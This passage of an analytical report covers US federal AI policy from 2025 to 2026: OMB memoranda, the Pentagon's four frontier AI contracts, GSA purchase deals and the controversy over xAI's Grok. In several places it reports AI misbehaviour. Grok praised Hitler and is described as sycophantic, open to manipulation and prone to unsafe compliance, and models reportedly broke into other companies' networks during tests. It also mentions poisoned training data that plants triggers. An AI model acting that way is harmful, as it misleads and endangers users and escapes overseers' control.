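In the 2024 rules, Young had encouraged limited pilots as a last stage of testing but did not exempt them from the safeguards. OMB now exempted a pilot of "limited scale and duration" if the agency's chief AI officer certified it and the agency kept a central record. The people involved should be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency should follow the normal practices "where practicable". OMB did not set a maximum number of people or months.

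Agencies had been subject to the old safeguards for only four months when OMB rescinded them, and they had another year to document the new ones. During that year, agencies could keep the old safeguards, but OMB no longer required them to.

Most everyday chatbot use fell outside the high-impact category. For that use, OMB told agencies to write a generative AI policy within 270 days, with "adequate safeguards" that each agency would define.

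### M-25-22: the new rules on buying

The Office of Management and Budget's purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), required contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using nonpublic agency data to train public or commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. Under M-24-10, agencies had only been asked to consider such a clause. The new memorandum also required agencies to favor American AI where the law allowed, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and judge early whether they were likely to put a product to high-impact use.

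OMB loosened its requirements for evidence about a model's behavior. The 2024 rules required agencies to compare chatbots under realistic conditions, but the new rules said only that agencies "should" seek realistic demonstrations and tests "where practicable". OMB left advice specific to generative AI for "playbooks" it would write later.

Like its predecessor, the memorandum excluded national security systems. It also excluded common commercial software in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It covered products that people buy mainly for their AI, such as ChatGPT.

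The new terms applied to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of existing contracts. OMB had rescinded the old terms in April, so neither set applied to solicitations issued in the six months between. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its purchasing schedule during that period.

### Did the 2024 rules slow adoption?

In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen further behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the new memoranda would remove unnecessary restrictions and make agencies more efficient. Neither official cited a delayed project or estimated the time lost.

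The 2024 safeguards and testing clauses were binding so briefly that they had little time to delay anything directly. Agencies may still have avoided some projects during 2024 because they expected the paperwork. OpenAI complained about a delay in FedRAMP, which neither the old nor the new memoranda governed. Barbaccia's point about procurement is therefore easier to support than a complaint about AI safeguards.

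The ACLU responded to the April memoranda by stressing that AI tools should be fair and safe before agencies deploy them, and that agencies need continuing monitoring and human oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. M-25-21 requires monitoring and oversight for high-impact uses, but it is more open to the ACLU's criticism on fairness because it retreats from the fairness tests.

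People disagreed about how much the new policies changed. A White House fact sheet, republished as the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, said they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change, since the policies kept chief AI officers, impact assessments and public lists of AI uses. Brookings is right about the administrative structure but gives too little weight to the protections for individuals that OMB dropped.

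### The October 2024 memorandum survives until 2026

The rules for national security systems lasted longer. Biden's National Security Memorandum, NSM-25, was separate from the executive order that Trump revoked. Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind it on his first day. But Trump left it in place for more than 16 months, so the October 2024 framework, including its list of prohibited uses, formally remained in effect while companies expanded their classified work during 2025.

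On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. It prohibits national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, but does not repeat the framework's more specific prohibitions, such as the one on nuclear weapons decisions. It orders officials to write a governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain more detailed limits. The policy is to follow M-25-21 as closely as appropriate.

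The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The first complaint is hard to apply to the whole document, because NSM-25 had itself told agencies to adopt general-purpose AI faster. The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only paid "lip service" to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, was less critical. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he saw more continuity than change, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

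### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators.

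According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute had focused on understanding AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. CAISI remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and would still test models by voluntary agreement with developers. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to compare American and foreign AI, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad.

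In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The institute's 2024 tests partly support MacKenzie's reading, because they already focused on biology, hacking and software development. But Lutnick's list did not mention models that mislead users or get facts wrong, the failures a federal office is most likely to encounter.

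### Claude Gov

Three days after Lutnick's announcement, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models built exclusively for US national security agencies. Only people working in classified environments could use them, and agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Anthropic changed the models themselves for Claude Gov, whereas ChatGPT Gov had put a general commercial model in a cloud the agency controlled.

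Anthropic said the new models were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. It also said they "refuse less" when working with classified information. An ordinary chatbot might refuse to summarize a document marked Secret because it could be a leak, but that refusal hinders an analyst who is cleared to read it. Anthropic did not say how it had changed this behavior, how often the new models still refused, or whether they had become more willing to help with other sensitive requests, such as those about weapons. Training a model to refuse less often with one kind of material could make it refuse less often with others, and tests would be needed to find out whether it did.

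Anthropic said in the announcement that Claude Gov had gone through the "same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but gave no results and named no outside tester. Using the same tests would allow comparison with the public models but would not show how well Claude Gov handled intelligence work. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quoted Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as saying the company had used feedback from its customers' operations. That feedback may have exposed errors that standard tests would miss.

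Anthropic suggested using its Claude Gov models for strategic planning, operational support and intelligence analysis. It did not say whether it had widened its 2024 contract exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis to cover planning and operational support. When a model refuses fewer requests, the customer gains no new contractual rights, but limits on use depend more on the contract.

### OpenAI for Government

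On June 16, OpenAI (2025) brought its government work together under the name OpenAI for Government. The program included ChatGPT Gov and existing projects with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. Its first new partnership was a pilot with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

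OpenAI also offered government customers direct support, advance information about its plans and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. It did not say how these models would differ from the public ones, whether they would refuse fewer requests, or how it would test them. The Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories were already deploying OpenAI models for scientific research and national security work.

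OpenAI again cited a pilot in Pennsylvania's state government as evidence that the tools were useful. Employees there found that ChatGPT saved them about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. In January, OpenAI had specified that this figure applied only to days when they used the tool, but its June announcement left that out. All uses in the Defense Department's pilot still had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

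## The Defense Department's four AI contracts of summer 2025

OpenAI's pilot with the Defense Department, announced on June 16, 2025, was the first of four nearly identical agreements. On July 14, the department's AI office, the CDAO, announced the other three, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops Grok (CDAO, 2025). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Until then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had reached the military mainly through other suppliers, such as Microsoft and Palantir. The agreements gave all four developers direct contracts, under which their engineers would work with the department on military problems.

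### The money and the term

All four were other transaction agreements for prototypes. At signing, the department committed far less than the ceiling, the most it could spend under each agreement. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an initial commitment of just under $2 million to OpenAI. The award notices for Anthropic and Google, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), list $1,999,998 for each company. A fourth notice names AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. This is probably xAI's contracting arm, because HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* shows the same terms and the next award number after Anthropic's. If so, the department committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million across the four agreements.

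Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security policy, said the $200 million ceiling reflected the department's trust in the company, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. A commitment of 1 percent of that amount looks more like a small trial. By the end of March 2026, the department had raised the recorded value of OpenAI's award by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, though public records may leave out classified spending.

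The notices estimated that the companies would finish the work by July 2026. The agreements last longer. Anthropic announced a two-year term, which runs to July 2027. OpenAI's agreement was due to end in June 2026, but the department extended it by a year.

Doug Matty, who ran the CDAO, said that commercially available products would speed up the use of advanced AI in combat tasks, intelligence and business systems. An official also told DefenseScoop that "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI was critical to making the force more lethal and its offices more efficient. The CDAO was already offering general-purpose models to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office through an Army service built on Ask Sage's software, so the department did not need these contracts merely to give people a chatbot.

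### What an agentic workflow does

The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In an agentic workflow, a person gives the model a goal, and the model works toward it in steps, using software tools and choosing each step based on the last result. The CDAO's announcement did not include an example, but OpenAI suggested three possible areas: health care for service members and their families, data on military programs and purchases, and cyber defense.

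Suppose a manager wants to know why spare parts for a helicopter keep arriving late. With an ordinary chatbot, the manager would find the contract files, paste in the relevant passages and ask for a summary. In an agentic workflow, the manager would ask the question once, and the model might then:

1. search the department's contract records for every order of the part;
2. take the delivery dates from Advana, the department's data analytics platform, and compare them with the promised dates;
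3. find that one supplier causes most of the delays, and look for other companies that have made the part;
4. draft an order to a second supplier and send it to a contracting officer for approval.

This could save the manager days of work, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch. If the model misses an amendment that postponed a delivery date, it may attribute the delay to the wrong supplier, and the contracting officer will see only a neat draft order. The department also has to decide which steps the model may complete alone, since searching a database is much less risky than placing an order.

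Military uses could follow the same pattern. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* described workflows that would read classified data, reason about it and make recommendations inside Advana and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence, targeting and command. An officer may have only minutes to check a recommendation about a target, and people may die if it is wrong.

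An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined". The company's ban on developing or using weapons still applied, but the announcements did not explain whether a workflow that ranked targets for a human commander would count as using a weapon.

### What the released contracts contain

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the outlet had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include paperwork from all four original agreements and some later amendments.

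The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They would give the department access to their best language models and work with the military to refine them for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Under an "information sharing" provision in all four agreements, the companies would also comment on the department's plans for adopting AI, brief it on how well their models performed and predict how the technology would develop. Google would also brief officials, in classified settings if necessary, on how adversaries used AI, and lead several seminars on using AI responsibly.

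The department could also give the companies briefings on military operations and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and test data based on its own tasks. The test data could be especially useful for safety, because a developer could use it to measure, for example, how often its model misreads an intelligence report. The Intercept did not report any minimum score that a model had to achieve.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would also join the department in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to a simulated crisis. These exercises can show whether officers understand what a model can do and who would notice a mistake, but they cannot measure how often the model makes mistakes.

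Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts provide for close and continuing cooperation, but the passages The Intercept quoted do not mention targeting. Goodfriend also argued that the companies' later "red lines" on autonomous weapons were hard to reconcile with contracts that covered "autonomous systems". That phrase could refer to anything from armed drones to software that patches computers, so it does not prove the companies had agreed to build autonomous weapons.

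The government blacked out many passages in the contracts. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it removed descriptions of deliverables added in new versions as the project grew. The public therefore knows more about what the companies first agreed to do than about what the department added later. It is also unclear whether every released page comes from a final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final versions, but its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the department and OpenAI said a 2026 document calling for models with "minimal refusal rates" was a draft.

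### Companies that forecast their own risks

The agreements also required the companies to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict what might go wrong with their next models. The reason given in the contracts was that the companies had expertise in forecasting and a clear view of coming developments. The department hoped to "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

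Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, was now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. Khlaaf saw a conflict of interest, because a company that sells a model has reasons to play down faults that could lose it the contract. In Khlaaf's view, developers had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and had favored risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. Khlaaf also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help design safeguards, because both had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf thought independent assessment would serve the public better.

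The department had a good reason to ask the companies. Months before a release, only the developer has used the new model, so an outsider would largely be guessing. Under the quoted clause, companies also only provide a forecast and do not decide whether their own models are safe enough for the military. Khlaaf's objection becomes much stronger if the department accepts the forecasts without testing the models itself, because it would then have no way to find out what a company had left out.

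### What the department checked before signing

Soon after the awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted for military work. An official replied that the department would assess the opportunities and risks "as part of" the prototyping, and that it was following "risk management practices" and applicable security policies. The statement did not mention any tests done before the contracts were signed, and the official would not elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

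Signing the contracts before testing is defensible for an experiment. The department could not test workflows that did not yet exist or judge uses that no one had chosen. It also needed security authorizations before putting government data into the new systems. But the models already existed, so the department could have compared their error rates on sample military tasks before choosing suppliers.

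Khlaaf accepted that some research contracts can go ahead without a risk assessment but thought these contracts needed one because the department intended them for critical national security problems. Such assessments usually take much longer than the department had spent on these deals. Khlaaf expected, based on published test results, that the four models would fall short of the normal standard for critical military systems. The experiments themselves could also cause harm. If the department trained a model further on sensitive data, an outsider might extract some of the data by studying the model's answers. An adversary could also plant text in the vast amounts of web material that developers use for training, so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a particular trigger. Even in office work, Khlaaf warned, small errors could accumulate and affect military decisions.

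Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the CDAO's predecessor, was more relaxed about experiments. He was "all for" letting people try the models but wanted evidence that they were reliable before anyone used them operationally. He wanted it to include both the companies' own test results and government tests. He could not see why the official had avoided the words "test and evaluation", since the department could discuss its approach without revealing anything sensitive.

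How much the government can test depends partly on what a company shares. Shanahan wanted to know whether the department had received the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Government experts could use the weights to examine and alter a model directly, rather than only sending it prompts and studying the answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The company pointed to its own safety testing, an international certificate for its AI management, and public rankings in which Claude did well at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and at avoiding false statements. These are relevant to model behavior, but none of them involves military work. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop.

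Shanahan was also certain that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial models against the rules. Official versions could reduce leaks from such use, but not the models' errors.

### How xAI joined the group

The CDAO's announcement described the four companies as leading American developers of frontier AI and gave no separate reason for including xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). Taylor and Ulmer reported for Reuters in May that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Musk and members of the xAI team at the Pentagon on May 21, less than eight weeks before the award.

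The meeting shows that Musk, who advised President Trump that year, had unusual access to Hegseth, but it is not evidence that Hegseth intervened in the award. HigherGov lists the agreement with AIQ Phase, like those with OpenAI and Anthropic, as openly competed, but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", so it is impossible to tell from the listing which other companies applied or how xAI compared with them. The department also had an ordinary reason to add a fourth supplier, which was to have more models to choose from.

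The department announced xAI's contract one week after a July 7 update to Grok. AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025) reported that Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its answers after the update. Senator Warren's office said Grok also called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. On the day of the announcement, Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that xAI had set up a government division and joined GSA's purchasing schedule, which allowed it to sell to civilian agencies.

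Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that xAI had caused the antisemitic answers by changing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so a week-old test may no longer reflect how the chatbot behaves. Khlaaf concluded more broadly that companies, and perhaps adversaries, could steer the answers the military receives.

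A military version of Grok could have its own system prompt, so the public chatbot's behavior does not show how the military version would behave. But xAI had released a change that produced flagrantly bad answers, which raises doubts about its testing, and the department, which had not described any testing of its own, was relying on the companies' testing. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* relayed The Verge's report that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently added safeguards because their newest models might soon be able to help people make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any such protections.

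### Senator Warren's questions

Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of Musk, wrote to Hegseth about xAI on September 10, 2025. The senator considered its contract "uniquely troubling" among the four and asked for answers by September 24. The main questions were:

- whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while Musk worked for the government;
- whether the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting operation Musk had led, had reviewed it;
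- what work xAI would do, and how the department planned to use Grok;
- who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure.

Warren also worried that xAI could keep and exploit the data it received. In May, before any of the four awards, she had asked more broadly how the department would stop companies from illegally using government data to train commercial AI. OMB's April 2025 ban on such training without an agency's consent did not cover national security systems, so protection for those systems depended on the department's own rules and contracts.

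A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department replies directly to members of Congress who write to it. The department has not published a reply. In March, after reports that the department would allow Grok on classified systems, Warren (2026) wrote again to ask whether Grok had gone through any test and evaluation. In a July letter, Warren (2026) complained of the department's "continued refusal" to answer questions about its AI contracts in general. The department may have answered some of the 2025 questions privately, but Warren mentions no reply in either later letter.

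### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Seven weeks before the July awards, Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress requires the Pentagon to have this office, which oversees tests of whether major weapons systems work in realistic conditions. The office is separate from those that buy the weapons, so it has less reason to excuse poor results.

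The office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff. Military Times (2025) reported that Hegseth's order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, cutting the total from 94 to 46. The order also ended the office's contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*.

Hegseth gave the official reason in a Department of Defense memorandum of May 27, 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the supply of the best systems to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people would be only a small part of that, so most of the savings presumably came from the contractors.

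The Stimson Center, a foreign policy research group, replied that a smaller office could oversee less testing, and that the military would endanger troops and waste more money on faulty weapons than it saved. In October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and warned that they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

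Khlaaf cited the cuts as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster and with less rigorous testing. The cuts probably made little difference to the four awards. The office concentrates on major weapons programs, and there is no evidence that it would have examined a $2 million software prototype before the department signed the contract. The loss of staff matters more if a model later becomes part of a large targeting or command system, which the office might have to assess with half as many people.

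### How a prototype can grow without a new competition

The department can expand a prototype agreement without inviting other companies to bid. Both sides sign an amended version, which can add tasks, time or money. The department had committed only 1 percent of each agreement's ceiling, so it could spend much more before reaching the limit.

A successful prototype can also lead to a production agreement, which can put the product into regular use on a much larger scale. The department can skip a new competition for that agreement only if the original award was competitive, so the word "competed" in the 2025 award records matters. The department's choice of suppliers for small experiments can therefore decide who gets the production contracts. OpenAI's spokesperson said in June 2025 that its project was "structured to lead into" a production agreement.

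There are good reasons for this shortcut. A company has little incentive to spend money on a successful prototype if a rival can win the production contract, and a second competition could delay the military by a year or more while the models go out of date. But the department may choose a supplier before it knows what it wants to use the model for, and neither an amendment nor a production agreement automatically triggers a new test of the model's behavior.

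In February 2026 the department amended its agreement with OpenAI to allow the company's models on classified networks. An amendment requires the company's consent, so a developer can try to renegotiate or refuse. According to Warren's July 2026 letter, the department had earlier agreed not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. When the department wanted a new agreement for classified networks without those limits, Anthropic refused to sign.

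## August to December 2025: government-wide purchase deals

Within weeks of the July 2025 defense contracts, the same companies were selling their models to civilian agencies as everyday office software. The White House had just directed agencies in its AI Action Plan to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit from them, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi*. On August 5, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. State and local governments could also order from the schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

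### The OneGov offers

GSA then negotiated prices through OneGov, a program started earlier that year in which it deals directly with technology makers for the whole government. GSA announced the first AI deal, with OpenAI, on August 6. By late September it had added models from four more companies. The last column of the table shows each product's FedRAMP status at the time.

| Product and date | Price per agency | Term | Eligible buyers | FedRAMP position |
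|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (August 6) | $1 | One year | Federal agencies | Pending |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government (August 12) | $1 | Up to one year | All three branches | Anthropic had no approval of its own; GSA described the government version as suitable for High-level work |
| Gemini for Government (August 21) | $0.47 | Through 2026 | Federal agencies | Google's cloud had approval at High |
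| Llama (September 22) | Free | No subscription | Federal agencies | Depends on where the agency runs it |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast (September 25) | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | An "upgrade path" to a compliant version |

GSA said Congress and the courts had to approve Anthropic's offer themselves and buy through their own contracts. Anthropic promised agencies access to its new models as it released them. According to GSA, Google's package let employees build their own AI agents. xAI assigned engineers to help agencies connect Grok to their work.

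The Llama arrangement was hardly a purchase. GSA (2025) said it spared agencies from negotiating individually, but according to Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025), there was nothing to negotiate because the models are free. MeriTalk reported that GSA had instead done "backend work" to make sure Llama met federal requirements.

The discounts were very large. Carahsoft's *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government*, a reseller's offer sheet, gave a list price of $360 per user per year and specified unlimited seats for participating agencies. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $5.4 million over 18 months at the list price, compared with 42 cents under the OneGov deal.

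### Security approval and FedRAMP 20x

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lacked their own FedRAMP authorization and still relied largely on cloud companies that had one, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*.

GSA had issued its own "authority to use" for ChatGPT Enterprise, which signals that a product has met security and compliance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. OpenAI told FedScoop that GSA was willing to share the authorization letter and supporting documents with other agencies. Officials at those agencies could then approve early use while the FedRAMP review was still under way. OpenAI also said it would not train its models on what federal employees typed or the answers they received.

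Grok was in the weakest position on security authorization. GSA (2025) offered agencies a path to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels, which implies that the basic 42-cent subscription was not aligned with them. An agency could still authorize the basic version itself, but it would have had less outside evidence.

GSA responded to the backlog with FedRAMP 20x, a redesigned process that replaces much of the written security package with automated checks. Stephen Ehikian, GSA's deputy administrator, said it shortened authorization from months to a few weeks. It also removed the need for an agency sponsor. OpenAI had earlier sought help from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the administration then mostly closed, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

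On August 12 the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize chatbots, and FedRAMP opened its fast track six days later. GSA (2025) acknowledged that prioritizing them would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects. FedRAMP did not test model behavior, so the faster review did not reduce such testing.

FedRAMP's fast-track authorizations took longer than planned. According to FedRAMP, ChatGPT Enterprise was due to complete authorization at the Low level by early November. On December 31, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still listed the first three Low authorizations as expected in January. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the Moderate level on April 27, 2026, when less than four months of the original one-dollar offer remained.

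### What GSA tested, and USAi

GSA said it wanted truthfulness, accuracy and "freedom from ideological bias", but neither its schedule announcement nor its later announcements of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals described any test for these qualities. A spokesperson later told FedScoop that every evaluation followed "rigorous safety protocols that prioritize data security and accuracy" (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*).

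The clearest account of testing concerns USAi, a free platform GSA opened in mid-August so agencies could try models before buying them. It grew out of GSAi, a chatbot GSA staff had used since March. Employees could chat with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, generate code and summarize documents, and programmers could connect the models to other software. The platform began as a six-month trial, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*.

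A GSA official told FedScoop that a model went through three evaluations before it joined USAi:

1. a safety test, which checked for problems such as hate speech;
2. a performance test of how well it answered questions;
3. red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail.

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said the agency approved "model families" that passed its evaluations, and that a safety board judged whether their behavior met its standards. Approving a whole family takes less work than approving each version, but two versions can behave quite differently.

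Agency administrators could see GSA's results and compare models on cost, speed, ease of use and sensitivity to bias. The results covered much more than a security review and came from the buyer instead of the seller. The tests were general, so a benefits office could learn which model answered questions best but not how often that model would misread a disability claim. GSA said the platform's dashboards tracked usage and an agency's "maturity" in adopting AI, but heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence that its answers are right.

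It is unclear how much protection GSA added to the models on USAi. GSA listed "system prompts and guardrails for safe AI use" among the platform's features, and Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025) also mentioned guardrails, along with central logging and bias evaluation. But *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) quoted the government as saying it did not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". In March 2026, GSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, agreed to develop clearer and more consistent tests for USAi.

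GSA built USAi for trying models before buying them, but GSA had already announced government-wide deals for two of the companies' products by the time USAi opened.

### How Grok reached the deal

Grok was missing from USAi at launch. GSA staff had met xAI representatives on June 4, and a Grok service agreement on Carahsoft's website was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". FedScoop reported that, according to Wired's sources, GSA had planned to announce an xAI deal alongside the others but dropped it after Grok praised Hitler in July. Carahsoft then removed xAI from its federal listings. GSA said that it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

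In late August, Wired published an email from Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm. "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH," he wrote, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. Grok was back in the catalogue by September. The email is good evidence that the White House intervened in the listing, but it does not show that anyone interfered with GSA's safety tests, which a different team ran.

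A GSA official described those tests in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The agency's AI safety team and some of its data scientists examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July answers, looked for their cause and checked for systematic bias. They gave the results to the office of the chief data officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. FedScoop did not report whether the team reproduced the answers, and the official's account did not cover Grok 4 Fast, which was also part of the deal.

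GSA had a test result for Grok before it announced the deal, which let any agency buy the model. But GSA still kept Grok off USAi, its own trial platform, because of internal safety testing, according to a news report summarized in Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported more of the findings. A GSA team had sent senior officials a report which found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases, meaning that Grok tended to carry out harmful requests unless whoever set it up had added protections. According to *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok*, Wilkins's summary of the Journal's article,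 the report also described Grok as sycophantic and open to manipulation.

This report may be consistent with the September clearance, because the clearance allowed use within certain guidelines and the report described Grok without protections. GSA has not published either document, so outsiders cannot check whether the guidelines required the missing protections or whether agencies that bought Grok received those protections. It is also unclear from the Journal's account whether the team wrote its report before or after the deal.

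Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA rigorously evaluates all frontier models, had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule. Ed Forst, the head of GSA, appears to have been more worried. His warning about Grok reached the White House, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, called a senior xAI executive, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*. The company replied that it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal's requests for comment. At the time, USAi's website displayed xAI's logo, on instructions GSA officials had received a few weeks earlier, but still did not offer Grok.

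### Three letters to the budget office

On August 28, 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups wrote to OMB director Russell Vought asking the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, Axios (2025) reported. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Color of Change, a civil rights group, organized the letter. Most of the groups opposed many of President Trump's policies, but they argued that Grok was ideologically biased and so violated his July order against "woke AI."

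Public Citizen's *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation* also cites OMB's rule that agencies must stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. That rule, from M-25-21, applies only to high-impact uses, so it could stop agencies from using Grok for benefit decisions but not for drafting memos.

The groups wrote again on October 29, after the GSA deal, in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) went to Vought on February 2, after Grok generated sexual images of real people without their consent and sexual images of children. The Yale Journal on Regulation published a legal argument that an agency must reconsider a purchase when a product's risks change materially, as Grok's had.

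The groups told Decrypt that OMB did not answer the first two letters. According to Common Dreams, Public Citizen said that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had repeatedly testified to the Senate that Grok violated the order. The testimony Hickok quotes is more general. In it, Kratsios says the "repercussions" for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking and accurate are "pretty harsh". GSA's list of current offers still included an offer of Grok for 42 cents that runs until March 2027.

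### The order against "woke AI" and M-26-04

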